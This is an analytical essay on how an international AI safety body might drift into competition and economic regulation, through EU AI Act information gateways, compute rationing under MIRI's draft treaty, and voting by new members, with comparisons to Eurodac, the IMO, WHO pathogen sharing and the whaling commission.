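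Data can prompt an investigation even if they're inadmissible as evidence. In a 1992 case about Spanish banks, the European Court of Justice held that national authorities couldn't use certain information from the European Commission's competition files as evidence in their own cases. But the authorities didn't have to suffer "acute amnesia", and could consider the information when deciding whether to open a case. Similarly, an authority that has seen a chip registry knows which company to investigate and what to ask for. It can then demand the same numbers from the company under its own powers.

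### The gateway in the EU AI Act

Article 74(2) of the EU AI Act is the clearest existing route for information from AI oversight to reach competition authorities. Market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that check whether products on sale are safe and lawful, enforce the Act's rules on most AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 74* gives the official text, which requires these regulators to send the Commission and national competition authorities an annual report that includes any information from their work that "may be of potential interest" for applying EU competition rules.

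Some of that information could be very sensitive. Where their tasks require it, the authorities get full access to the documentation and training data of high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes many systems used in policing, border control and the courts. They can also obtain a system's source code, but only if they need it to check whether the system meets the high-risk requirements and other tests have proved insufficient.

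When the European Commission demands information from a company in a competition investigation, it must say what it suspects and ask only for what it needs. In 2016 the Court of Justice annulled a demand to the cement company HeidelbergCement because the Commission hadn't explained its suspicions clearly enough. Under Article 74(2) of the EU AI Act, competition authorities can receive information without having to explain a suspicion. A safety regulator collects the information for safety reasons, from companies that need not be suspected of breaking competition law, and must then pass on anything that may interest competition authorities.

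There is therefore a serious argument that the gateway extends the investigative reach of competition authorities. They can receive information before they suspect anyone, and it may include details about algorithms and training data that a company would otherwise fight to withhold. The strong form of the argument is that the Act creates a standing check on AI companies' compliance with competition law, and that authorities will undoubtedly use it to open cases.

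The argument is right about the legal change, but its claims about practice are too strong. Article 74(2) only has safety regulators pass information to competition authorities, so a competition authority can't use it to order a safety regulator to look for something. The difference from ordinary competition powers is also smaller than it seems, because the Commission can already open an inquiry into a whole sector without suspecting any particular company.

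Lawmakers also slowed the gateway down. The Commission's 2021 proposal and the Parliament's amended version would both have required the authorities to report such information "without delay", but the final Act requires them to report it "annually". The Act still says that some bank supervisors should tell the European Central Bank without delay about anything relevant to its supervision, which suggests that the drafters chose the slower schedule deliberately. The delay matters in merger control because the first phase of an EU merger review normally lasts 25 working days, so a yearly report will often arrive after the decision.

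Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025), in *Market Surveillance and Control of AI Systems in the Union Market*, call the article's approach to cooperation "rather vague" and note that it doesn't say how authorities should exchange information. They worry that this will weaken enforcement. An eager authority might also share too much if nobody has set a limit. The paper cites a 2023 judgment in which the Court of Justice stressed that authorities must cooperate and help each other fulfil their mandates. In that case, Germany's competition authority had examined how Facebook handled personal data while investigating its market power, so competition enforcement was already extending into another regulator's subject.

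EU legislators wrote the duty into the Act from the start, so this isn't drift. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou also describe fair conditions between companies as a traditional goal of EU market surveillance. A body limited to catastrophic risk would have no such goal. If its secretariat began sending chip data to competition authorities, the body's work would have widened, even if it issued no rule on mergers and left every binding decision to others.

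### Frontier models and the missing evidence

A catastrophe-only body would deal mostly with frontier models, which Article 74(2) doesn't clearly cover. Article 88, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise general-purpose AI models, which can underlie many products. The Commission must entrust that work to its AI Office. The annual reporting duty falls on market surveillance authorities, so the Office doesn't appear to owe a report on what it learns about those models.

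The separation has gaps, however. A market surveillance authority that needs help with its own tasks can ask the Commission to use its powers over a model, and anything the authority learns that way could end up in its annual report. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* notes that the AI Office also oversees AI systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. If the Office takes on the duties of a market surveillance authority for those systems, Article 74(2) might apply to it after all.

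A more basic problem is that the Commission is also the EU's competition authority, so the officials who read a developer's safety documents work for the same institution as those who investigate its mergers. Article 91 requires the Commission to state the legal basis and purpose of each request to a model provider. This makes it harder to collect competition data on a safety pretext, but keeping the files in a separate organization would be a much stronger protection.

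Enforcement of the EU's AI Act against AI models began on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq gives it as 29 August.

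Some of the requests concerned security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release, which a body limited to catastrophic risk would probably ask about too. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training content, and concerned how those companies complied with copyright rules. The Act covers copyright, so this wasn't function creep, but it shows how easily an office with a wide mandate can use the same power for safety and for a commercial dispute over copyright.

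By early December 2026 no competition authority appeared to have announced a case based on an Article 74(2) report. It was too early to tell whether authorities would use the gateway, because enforcement was only four months old and a report could prompt an investigation long before anyone announced it. Most rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security. Many governments were also slow to prepare. In April 2026 the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed a national contact point for only eight of the 27 member states, and three of those appointments were still awaiting final adoption.

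### What Article 78 stops

The Act's main protection for companies is its confidentiality article, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* reproduces. Authorities must protect trade secrets and source code. They may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers, and must delete it as soon as it is no longer needed for the purpose for which they obtained it.

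Without paragraph 4, these rules would seem to prevent almost all reuse. That paragraph preserves the authorities' rights and obligations to exchange information, including the obligation in Article 74(2), so a company probably can't block a report to a competition authority just by pointing out that the information is confidential.

Article 78 is more useful as a limit on what gets into the files. A regulator shouldn't ask for a developer's confidential price list merely because the competition authority would like to see it. The deletion rule is also a useful limit on annual reporting. If a regulator finishes a safety check in February and deletes the data in March, its report at the end of the year can contain only what its staff kept in their findings. Under the earlier "without delay" wording, the regulator might have passed on the full data before deleting them. But a regulator could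 argue that paragraph 4 lets it keep the data until it has met its reporting duty, and it's unclear whether that argument would succeed.

The article also requires consultation before an authority discloses some information it received in confidence. As worded, this seems to apply only to certain systems that police, border or asylum authorities use, and only where disclosure would endanger security, so it would not protect a company's chip numbers.

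### A hypothetical merger

Suppose a registry shows that four companies own all the chips used for frontier AI, with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. The two smallest companies want to merge. Economists at a competition authority would often begin with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which measures how concentrated a market is by adding the squares of the companies' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a hundred equal companies score 100. If the authority treated chip shares as market shares, the index before the merger would be

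$$40^2+30^2+20^2+10^2=3{,}000$$

and afterwards it would be

$$40^2+30^2+30^2=3{,}400$$

The 2023 US merger guidelines presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 to a level above 1,800. This merger would far exceed both thresholds. The companies would have to rebut the presumption, perhaps by arguing that they need to combine to challenge the market leader.

However, a company's chip share can differ from its market share, which normally measures what it sells rather than what it uses to make it. A company may leave half its chips idle or use most of them to rank advertisements. Newer chips do far more work than older ones, and a company with efficient algorithms can serve more customers with the same hardware. "Frontier AI" may also be more than one market, if customers who buy coding assistants wouldn't consider the models that biologists buy.

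Renting alone can change the result completely. Suppose the largest company is a cloud provider that rents half its chips, or 20 percent of the total, to the smallest company. If the registry records who uses the chips instead of who owns them, the shares become 20, 30, 20 and 30 percent. The index before the merger falls to 2,600:

$$20^2+30^2+20^2+30^2=2{,}600$$

The same two companies would now have a combined share of 50 percent, so the merger would raise the index to 3,800:

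$$20^2+30^2+50^2=3{,}800$$

The market now looks less concentrated, but the merger adds 1,200 points instead of 400. Safety inspectors would have good reason to record owners and buildings, because they want to know where the chips are. But a competition authority that relied on those records would badly underestimate the effect of the merger in this example.

If two companies' models perform almost equally well on the tasks customers use them for, customers can probably switch between them, and a merger would remove a close rival. A catastrophe-only body's evaluation results would be a poor guide to this, because the body would test whether models help people make pathogens or carry out cyberattacks, and very few customers choose a model on that basis.

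### Eurodac and the test-ban network

Eurodac, the EU's database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, began operating in 2003 to help governments decide which member state was responsible for an asylum claim. Police access was not part of its original purpose. The European Commission proposed it in 2009, dropped it in 2010 and revived it in 2012. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, objected that the Commission hadn't shown that police needed it. EU legislators approved police access anyway in 2013, and from July 2015 police could search the database when investigating terrorism and other serious crimes.

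The 2013 regulation limited police searches of the database. Police had to search certain other databases first, have reasonable grounds for thinking that a search would help in a specific case, and have a separate authority check the request. But in 2024 legislators added facial images, lowered the minimum age for collecting data from fourteen to six, and gave the system a larger role in controlling irregular migration.

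Reusing monitoring data can also be beneficial, as it was with the network that detects nuclear tests. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for sensors around the world to detect nuclear explosions, and its seismic and underwater stations also pick up earthquakes. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 killed more than 200,000 people, the signatory states, acting through the treaty's Preparatory Commission, let tsunami warning centres receive data on a trial basis. In 2006 they approved lasting arrangements that allowed the centres to sign agreements to get the data.

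Each reuse was authorized differently. Legislators amended the Eurodac law. The test-ban signatories made a decision within their organization without amending the treaty, although the treaty already barred interpreting it as a restriction on exchanging data for scientific purposes. Article 74(2) was in the AI Act's original text.

Whether a reuse was formally authorized is a poor guide to how objectionable it is. A full legislature approved the reuse of Eurodac data, but the reuse created a new risk of police attention for people who had no choice about giving their fingerprints. The tsunami arrangement needed less legal work and disadvantaged hardly anyone, because earlier warnings for coastal towns don't harm any government.

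Competition policy is closer to Eurodac in this respect, because a company that supplies data for safety might become the target of a case. AI companies have far more lawyers than asylum seekers do, and some have governments that will defend them, so a formal gateway is harder to pass. But the Eurodac proposal succeeded only after it had failed once. This is a good reason to delete data that is no longer required for the safety work, so that officials can't reuse it if a failed proposal is revived.

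### How the chemical weapons treaty handles secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, opens ordinary commercial chemical plants to international inspectors. Companies worried that inspections would expose their trade secrets, so the drafters added an annex on confidentiality. The organization that runs the inspections may ask only for the minimum information it needs. Only staff who need the information for their work may see it, and staff must sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. A special commission considers disputes about breaches.

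The organization may release information about a member state only with that state's express consent, with some exceptions for general information and for the convention's own needs. A state that receives confidential information from the organization may use it only in connection with its rights and obligations under the convention. On a plain reading, a government that learned a foreign company's production figures this way couldn't give them to its competition authority.

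The chemical weapons rules restrict reuse much more than Article 78 of the AI Act does, because they limit how information is used even after it leaves the organization, whereas Article 78 allows sharing when other duties require it. The founders of an AI body could copy this restriction almost word for word, but they would need to be stricter about aggregate data. A few companies own a large share of AI chips, so even a national total might identify one of them.

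The consent requirement only partly limits the use of this data in competition policy, because the state gives consent, not the company. A government in a dispute with one of its own AI developers could agree to release that developer's data, and the developer would have no veto under the treaty. An official bound by a confidentiality rule could also still act on what he has read, for example by suggesting to a colleague that a certain merger deserves a closer look.

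### Whether the gain is worth it

Competition authorities would gain something from the data, but probably not much in rich countries, where they already have strong powers to demand information. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies. It did this for a study, without accusing any of them of breaking the law. Companies that notify authorities of a merger must also supply market data.

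The EU has another tool in the Digital Markets Act, which places special duties on the largest online platforms. In a paper published by the European Commission (2025), a group of EU digital regulators concluded that this law could already help keep AI markets open, but asked for more clarity about which AI services it covers. MLex's *AI and cloud warrant further DMA scrutiny, EU’s review report says* reported that the Commission would prioritize AI and cloud services when applying the law.

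For authorities like these, a safety registry would be most useful for checking what companies tell them. If a company declared 400,000 chips to inspectors but told merger officials that it had 250,000, it would have to explain the difference. The case for reuse is stronger in smaller and poorer countries, where a competition authority may have no practical way to make a foreign AI company answer its questions. If such countries joined the body, some of them might reasonably ask why they should help run a registry but not use its data on their suppliers.

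The cost is that companies may report less honestly. Suppose a company has had an incident that nobody else knows about. Let $c$ be the ordinary cost of reporting it, $q$ the chance that the report leads to a competition case, $L$ the loss from such a case, $p$ the chance that inspectors discover the incident if the company hides it, and $F$ the penalty for hiding it. A company that cares only about money will report if

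$$c+qL<pF$$

In an invented example, reporting an incident costs a company \$5 million, a hidden incident has a 30 percent chance of being discovered, and the penalty for hiding one is \$50 million. Hiding the incident costs \$15 million on average, so the company reports it. If reporting also carries a 2 percent chance of a competition case that costs \$1 billion, the expected cost of reporting rises to \$25 million, and the company hides the incident. The founders could restore the incentive to report by raising the penalty above about \$83 million, but they would then be making the safety rules harsher to compensate for a policy unrelated to safety.

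To deal with this problem, the United States has since 1976 let pilots report near misses and mistakes to NASA, which has no power over their licences. The Federal Aviation Administration, which does have that power, may not use those reports to punish pilots, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. The regulator gives up some enforcement to learn about dangers sooner, and a body trying to prevent catastrophes should usually do the same.

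The deterrent effect would vary between kinds of data. Inspectors can compare a chip registry with manufacturers' sales records and then count the chips, so a company that understated its holdings would take a considerable risk. Incident reports and early access to unreleased models depend much more on goodwill, and they contain the least that a competition authority could use. Barring their reuse would therefore cost competition policy very little. The registry is the harder case because it's the file that competition authorities would most want, and honest reporting probably wouldn't collapse if they got it. (Limits on compute would affect the market more directly, whatever happened to the registry.)

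Between rival powers, though, even the registry would be highly contentious. In December 2024, during a dispute with the United States over chip exports, China's market regulator opened an antitrust investigation into the American chip company Nvidia. In September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the law. Whatever the merits of that case, any American government would be reluctant to give Chinese officials a list of its companies' chips if they could pass it to the same regulator. Chinese officials would have similar worries about American agencies. A treaty that both countries signed is therefore very unlikely to contain anything like Article 74(2). The data would more likely reach a regulator through a private conversation between two officials of the same government, which would be almost impossible to prove.

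## How limits on computing power become economic regulation

A body limited to catastrophic risk could end up making economic policy by rationing something that companies need, even if it never changed its definition of catastrophe or shared its data with anyone. A cap on training runs or chip production affects who can build or sell AI, and the states and firms that lose out will ask for quotas, exemptions, technology or money. The body then has to choose among these requests.

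### What MIRI's draft would ration

The MIRI draft is the best text for tracing this because Scher and colleagues put numbers on nearly everything. Besides banning training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and requiring approval for those above $10^{22}$, they would prohibit further training of existing models beyond $10^{23}$. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a facility that the government had declared to the technical body. Each government would hand over its register of these clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. It would also give 14 days' notice of any transfer of AI chips, and each transfer would need the technical body's approval.

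Sales of AI chips between member states would be approved by default, and sales to non-members would be denied by default. The Executive Council would have to agree by consensus to each transfer of chip-making machines, even between members, after assessing the risk that the buyer's country would divert the machines or leave the agreement. The council could also limit how many AI chips the world produces in a year.

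Limits on computing power look enforceable because so few companies are involved in making AI chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors they contain, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce those processors. For the same reason, each of the body's decisions would help or hurt a few identifiable companies.

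### A newcomer with 512 chips

Suppose a country of 80 million people has joined. It has no frontier developer, and its companies and universities own 3,000 H100s between them. One of these companies owns 512 H100s, which would cost about \$16 million at 2025 prices, and wants to train a general-purpose language model from scratch.

At the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s would reach the approval threshold in 7.3 days. The company has 32 times as many chips, so it would get there in

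$$\frac{7.3\times 24}{32}\approx 5.5\ \text{hours}$$

and the outright ban in a hundred times as long, or about 23 days. Almost any serious training run would therefore need approval. The government's advance report would have to include all the code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, would each have to approve it in writing, and the company could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body would share information about the run with the American and Chinese governments, whose countries are probably home to the company's main competitors.

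The company would have to stop training after 23 days. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, with about $3\times10^{24}$ operations, so the newcomer's largest legal model could use only a third as many. The established companies could keep selling models they had trained before the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded the limit, and the agreement would prohibit anyone from building such models again.

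To get around this, the newcomer could download another developer's openly released large model and adapt it with up to $10^{23}$ operations, which would take its chips a little over two days. It could also use better algorithms, which have historically cut the computing power needed for a given ability to about a third each year. At that rate, methods from a year after V3 could match V3 within the limit. But Article VIII restricts the research behind this trend, so the newcomer couldn't count on catching up with later models. The article's limits on chip research would also make it very hard for another chip designer to overtake Nvidia.

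### A country that wants more chips

The country's government could buy more chips fairly easily, but it would probably never get the machines to make its own chips. It has no seat on the Executive Council. It can recommend amendments, but the council can ignore them. To leave, it would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.

Of all the provisions, the cap on chip production would make it hardest for the body to stay out of economic policy. According to the draft, the cap should allow for replacing old chips and for "modest expansion for approved applications". The draft has no rule for dividing the expansion among countries, and someone would have to decide which applications to approve.

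Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world has 8 million H100-equivalents, that each lasts four years, and that the council allows 2.2 million new ones a year. Two million replace old chips and 200,000 are extra. If the extra chips go to countries in proportion to what they already own, this country gets

$$200{,}000\times\frac{3{,}000}{8{,}000{,}000}=75$$

chips a year. If the council divides them by population, the country has about 1 percent of the world's people and gets 2,000. The world has the same number of chips either way, and inspectors watch all the large clusters. Shares can matter for safety when they are very lopsided, because a country with most of the world's chips could race ahead if it left. But 2,000 chips wouldn't take anybody to superintelligence. A safety mandate can justify the figure of 200,000, but it gives the council hardly any basis for choosing between 75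 and 2,000.

The council could refuse to choose and let chipmakers sell to the highest bidder. The largest technology companies would then probably buy most of the extra chips, and the scarcity would raise chipmakers' profits. Or the council could auction permits. At \$10,000 each (again invented), 200,000 permits would raise \$2 billion a year, and governments would argue over how to spend it.

### Economic effects and economic aims

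Whether a decision is economic regulation depends on the reason for it, so the newcomer's troubles don't make the training limit economic regulation. A fairly simple test is whether the body would decide the same way if the danger were the same but someone else profited. Scher and colleagues would presumably want the limit of $10^{24}$ whichever company was ahead, so the limit passes, but a council that raised it for one country's struggling developer would fail.

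The MIRI draft contains powers that would let the body grant most of what a disappointed state or firm might ask for:

| Request | Power to grant it | A safety reason for the decision | An economic reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| More new chips | The council may cap yearly production | A country with too many chips could race ahead after leaving | The country has fewer chips than its neighbours |
| Permission for a larger training run | The technical body may exempt activities it considers safe, such as medical technology | The model can only read X-rays | The developer is losing customers |
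| Machines for making chips | The council may approve transfers by consensus | The country is unlikely to divert them or leave | The country wants its own chip industry |
| A share of AI income | None | The country won't join without it | Rich countries should help poor ones |

The test works less well for the entry about joining. If a country would leave unless it got 2,000 chips, then giving it the chips does reduce the danger, since a non-member might host a secret project. But a council could defend nearly any economic concession as necessary to secure a country's membership. A single concession of this kind looks like ordinary diplomacy. If the body set up an office to assess every country's need for chips each year, it would be allocating production, and it would have drifted into economic regulation even if it gave a safety reason for each allocation.

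Companies would press for favourable decisions too. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers how governments might relax a training limit like MIRI's, probably through gradual increases. Finke expects companies with a stake in frontier AI to work hard to meet the formal condition for each increase, whether or not the danger has passed. Others might try to keep the limit after it had become unnecessary, such as a company whose old model competitors could not legally match. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties Finke surveyed sets specific criteria for ending the treaty altogether, so a market advantage that began as a side effect of the limit could last for a very long time.

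### Promising the benefits at the start

Some proposals would write benefit sharing into the founding treaty. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a treaty that covers sharing AI's benefits, reducing global risks and making legitimate decisions about AI's future. Separate protocols would supply the details. The priority would be a protocol on public safety, which could leave low-risk AI alone, license riskier systems, confine very risky ones to an international laboratory and prohibit the most dangerous. Other possible protocols would cover access, benefit sharing, concentration and manipulation, which come close to the two subjects that a catastrophe-only body would leave to states, content and the economy.

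They argue for promising redistribution early because governments and companies are more likely to accept such a promise, and to keep it, if they make it before anyone has earned the money. They cite the Windfall Clause, a proposal that AI companies commit in advance to donating their profits above a very high level, for example one percent of world output. That threshold is more than \$1 trillion a year, so signing would cost a company nothing today.

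Chesterman and Hall (2026), who were both involved in the UN's advisory body on AI, also combine the two aims in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*. They propose an international agency that would support common safety standards and help share the gains more fairly. It would not license every model, and a coalition of willing states could start it without waiting for the United States and China. The agency would have much less to ration than MIRI's technical body, so fewer states would ask it for exemptions.

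Even the MIRI draft contains a mild version of the idea. Its preamble refers to preserving access to the benefits of AI, and Scher and colleagues modelled it on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which combines the goal of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons with the principle that peaceful nuclear technology should be available to all members.

Supporters of benefit sharing can argue that it is a bargain that wins members, not drift. If the United States and China keep to the limits, the country with 3,000 chips is nearly as safe outside the agreement as inside it. Safety alone therefore gives it little reason to accept foreign inspectors, but a share of the benefits would give it one. And if every founder agreed to that share, the body hasn't moved beyond the subject its founders chose.

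This is right as far as it goes, but such a body isn't limited to catastrophic risk, and it can't assure states that it will stay out of their markets. The wording of the founding text also matters a great deal. If it entitled each member to 25 extra chips a year per million inhabitants, the country above would get its 2,000 and the secretariat would only have to do the multiplication. If it entitled members to a "fair share", the body would have to invent an economic policy that the founders had not agreed on when they signed.

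States may also make the bargain later. The MIRI agreement would begin with few members and try to add nearly every other state, and some of those states might demand economic terms that the founders had deliberately left out. Adding those terms would be drift, even if it made the agreement safer.

### The International Maritime Organization

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that makes rules for ships, is a good test because governments tried to keep it out of economics from the beginning. Its 1948 founding convention dealt mainly with technical matters such as safety at sea, but also included among its functions encouraging governments to remove discrimination and unnecessary restrictions in shipping, and considering unfair restrictive practices by shipping companies.

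Several countries with large merchant fleets disliked these clauses. Their opposition helped delay the convention's entry into force for ten years, until 1958, though it also needed 21 members, including seven with at least a million tons of shipping each. When Norway, Sweden and other Nordic countries joined, they declared that they might have to consider withdrawing if the organization moved into purely commercial or economic matters.

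The organization left the economic clauses largely unused. When developing countries wanted rules on how shipping lines divided up cargo, they negotiated a code in 1974 through the UN's trade and development body instead. The organization remained technical for several decades even though its founding text gave it some economic powers, probably because the members who owned the ships wanted it that way.

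The International Maritime Organization's remit did widen to include pollution. In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall and spilled its oil, and in 1973 governments adopted a treaty on pollution from ships, known as MARPOL. They later amended the organization's convention to cover pollution and added rules on air pollution. Since 2020 these rules have limited the sulphur in most ships' fuel to 0.5 percent, down from 3.5 percent. The economic effects were large because shipowners had to buy more expensive fuel or install equipment to clean their ships' exhaust, but the rules were intended to reduce air pollution.

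The current dispute is over a measure that also has some economic aims. In April 2025 the IMO's environment committee approved a draft Net-Zero Framework, which would set progressively tighter limits on emissions from marine fuels and charge ships that exceed them. It would apply to oceangoing ships of more than 5,000 gross tons, which produce over 85 percent of shipping emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026). The money would reward low-emission ships and help countries vulnerable to climate change with their own transition.

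A charge that makes dirty fuel less attractive passes the test above, because it would serve its purpose whoever owned the ships. The payments to vulnerable countries are different, because their purpose is to benefit particular recipients. They also helped make the deal possible. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026) reports that Tristan Smith, a professor of energy and transport at University College London, credits a balance between support for the industry and support for low-income countries with enabling the framework. Members who would bear the costs of a rule asked for something in return, and the organization then had to design a fund.

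When the International Maritime Organization's Net-Zero Framework came up for adoption in October 2025, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year and won by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. The Trump administration had threatened retaliation against countries that supported the plan, according to National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). In March 2026 the United States asked the organization to drop it entirely. *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback* (Schuler, 2026) reported that the State Department called it a global carbon tax. Oil-producing states objected too, but they were also bargaining over the proceeds and wanted any framework to share its benefits fairly.

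Support recovered somewhat in the spring. Ship & Bunker's *MEPC 84* counted 59 countries for the framework and 51 that wanted to reopen it. Ten of the supporters had previously abstained. But in five days of talks in late November, members failed to agree on the targets or the financial incentives, and on 4 December the organization postponed adoption until October 2027. The economic part faces the most opposition, according to Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships*, and members may replace it with a weaker version that would raise less money. Tuvalu is threatening to go to international courts instead.

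Sceptics of narrow mandates can fairly say that an agency founded mainly for safety at sea has drafted a worldwide emissions charge and a fund to spend it. Defenders can reply that this took 77 years and that the members still haven't adopted it. The outcome so far supports the defenders, but the case is good evidence that a technical body can develop an economic remedy without anyone setting out to change its subject. It is also evidence that governments resist a rule that collects money much harder than a fuel standard that only raises costs.

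An AI body modelled on MIRI's draft would be harder to push in this direction, because the United States or China could block a charge alone, whereas the United States needed a coalition to block one at the IMO. The draft also has the council's members fund the budget, so the technical body would have no income from permits or fines to distribute. Founders worried about this could also forbid the body to raise its own revenue, though they would still have to decide who gets the scarce chips.

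### Pathogens in exchange for vaccines

The World Health Organization (WHO) has a similar problem because states can withhold samples and genetic sequences of dangerous new pathogens, which laboratories and drug companies need to make vaccines. Many poorer countries fear that they will provide the pathogens and then be unable to buy the vaccines. Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu for this reason in 2007. In 2011 WHO members agreed on a framework for pandemic influenza under which manufacturers that receive samples sign contracts to provide vaccines, other products or technology in return.

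The WHO Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty from the older International Health Regulations, would extend this kind of exchange to other pathogens with pandemic potential. States adopted it in May 2025 but left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing. Article 12 contains the main terms, which Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), though hostile, describes clearly. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20 percent of its production of relevant vaccines, treatments and tests, donating at least half of that share and reserving the rest at affordable prices.

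A rule that reserves a fifth of production and addresses prices is economic regulation in substance, even though its purpose is health and it would bind manufacturers by contract. States negotiated it openly in a pandemic treaty, so it isn't an example of drift. The agreement shows that a large economic bargain may be necessary even for a safety measure that nearly everyone says they want.

It also shows how long the bargain can take. The annex was due in May 2026, but members then gave themselves another year. Rich countries have been arguing for anonymous access to genetic sequences, which would make it practically impossible to hold users to any obligation, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Developing countries want binding contracts with drug companies, and their regional groups pressed for these when talks resumed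 in September, according to *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026).

By July, African states and the European Union had each proposed a model. Both models include a WHO-coordinated network of laboratories and legally binding contracts, according to Buder (2026) in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, so the gap is narrower than the speeches suggest. The models differ over who holds the samples and data, on what conditions others can use them, and when a company's obligations begin. Under the African model, as described in UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post*, states or regions would keep control of the materials, and a manufacturer would need one agreement with the country or regional hub and another with the WHO.

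Two weeks of talks in November ended without a final text. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports progress on both access and benefits, with three more sessions planned before the new deadline in May 2027. Countries can't sign or ratify the agreement until members finish the annex, so the unresolved economic terms are also holding up the parts of the treaty that have nothing to do with who gets vaccines.

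A country without a frontier developer has less bargaining power over AI than Indonesia had over bird flu, because it has nothing the leading powers need as much as they needed Indonesia's virus samples. It can refuse to sign, but under the MIRI draft it would then lose access to AI chips. Countries with strong AI researchers, cheap electricity or a place in the chip supply chain could ask for much more. Scher and colleagues themselves estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years, which gives that developer's government good reason to demand something in return for joining. A body that could not deny chips to outsiders, such as the voluntary coalition that Chesterman and Hall describe, would have to offer nearly every country benefits to join.

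## New members and changed majorities

A country that joins an AI body in return for chips or money also gets a vote, and it doesn't have to vote as the founders would have. If enough such countries join, they can, under the founders' voting rule, give the body work that most of the founders opposed.

This route depends on majority voting and on open accession, under which any state that accepts the founding text can join without the existing members' approval.

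### How many recruits it takes

Suppose 20 states create a body limited to catastrophic risk. Eight want it to regulate AI-generated political content, and the other 12 oppose this. The eight can't win a vote, so they look for new members who agree with them. Assume everyone votes, the 12 never change their minds, and every newcomer sides with the eight.

Under a three-quarters rule, the eight need three supporters for each opponent. Against 12 opponents that makes 36, so they need 28 recruits. In general, if a proposal needs a share $q$ of the votes and $o$ members oppose it, the number of supporters $s$ must satisfy

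$$s \ge \frac{q}{1-q}\,o$$

A two-thirds rule requires two supporters for each opponent instead of three, so the eight need 16 recruits to reach 24 votes against 12. Under a simple majority, they need only five recruits to reach 13.

Five new members is not many, given that the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in Shanghai in July 2026, gained nine in its first month.

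In practice, many organizations count only the votes for and against, so an opponent who abstains to avoid a quarrel lowers the number of supporters needed. If six of the 12 opponents abstained, 18 supporters would satisfy the three-quarters rule, and the eight would need only ten recruits. Opponents can recruit too, and under that rule each new vote against raises the number of supporters needed by three.

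Organizations also tend to reserve high voting thresholds for binding rules and amendments, and let a simple majority pass declarations or set the programme of work. In the example, five newcomers couldn't give the body power over political content, but they could tell its staff to start studying such content.

### The whaling commission changes hands

Something very similar happened at the International Whaling Commission (IWC). Its 1946 treaty aimed to conserve whales and so "make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry". Any country can join for a modest fee, and each member has one vote and no veto (Dippel 2015, *Foreign Aid and Voting in International Organizations*). Changes to catch limits need three-quarters of the votes cast.

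In 1979 the commission had 23 members, ten of which were hunting whales commercially (Brown, 1980, *Thirty-First Annual Meeting of the International Whaling Commission, 1979*). If all ten had voted against a ban, it would have needed 30 votes to pass, more than the whole membership.

A narrower proposal to ban the hunting of sperm whales nearly passed in 1980. It got 14 votes to six, or 70 percent, with four abstentions. The Press' *I.W.C. rejects bid to ban sperm-whale hunt* (1980) reported that Canada was the only non-whaling country to vote against the proposal, which would have passed with Canada's vote.

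Two years later the commission voted by 25 to seven, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. A staff report in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Review of the 34th International Whaling Commission Meeting* (1982) gives the roll call. Twelve of the 25 supporters, including Kenya, India, Monaco, Costa Rica and several small Caribbean islands, had not taken part in the 1980 vote. Two other newcomers, China and the Philippines, abstained, and no newcomer voted against. Countries that had also voted in 1980 supported the ban by 13 to seven, or 65 percent, which was short of the required three-quarters, so the ban would have failed without the new members.

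According to the same staff report, the ban passed partly because of new members, but also because the whalers' poor data made uncommitted governments more cautious and the ban's supporters chose their tactics carefully. Some supporters feared that the whaling countries would leave the commission together, so to keep them in, the majority delayed the ban by three years and allowed about 6,000 more whales in the next year's quotas than one of the commission's committees had recommended. Even then, two more votes against would have defeated the proposal.

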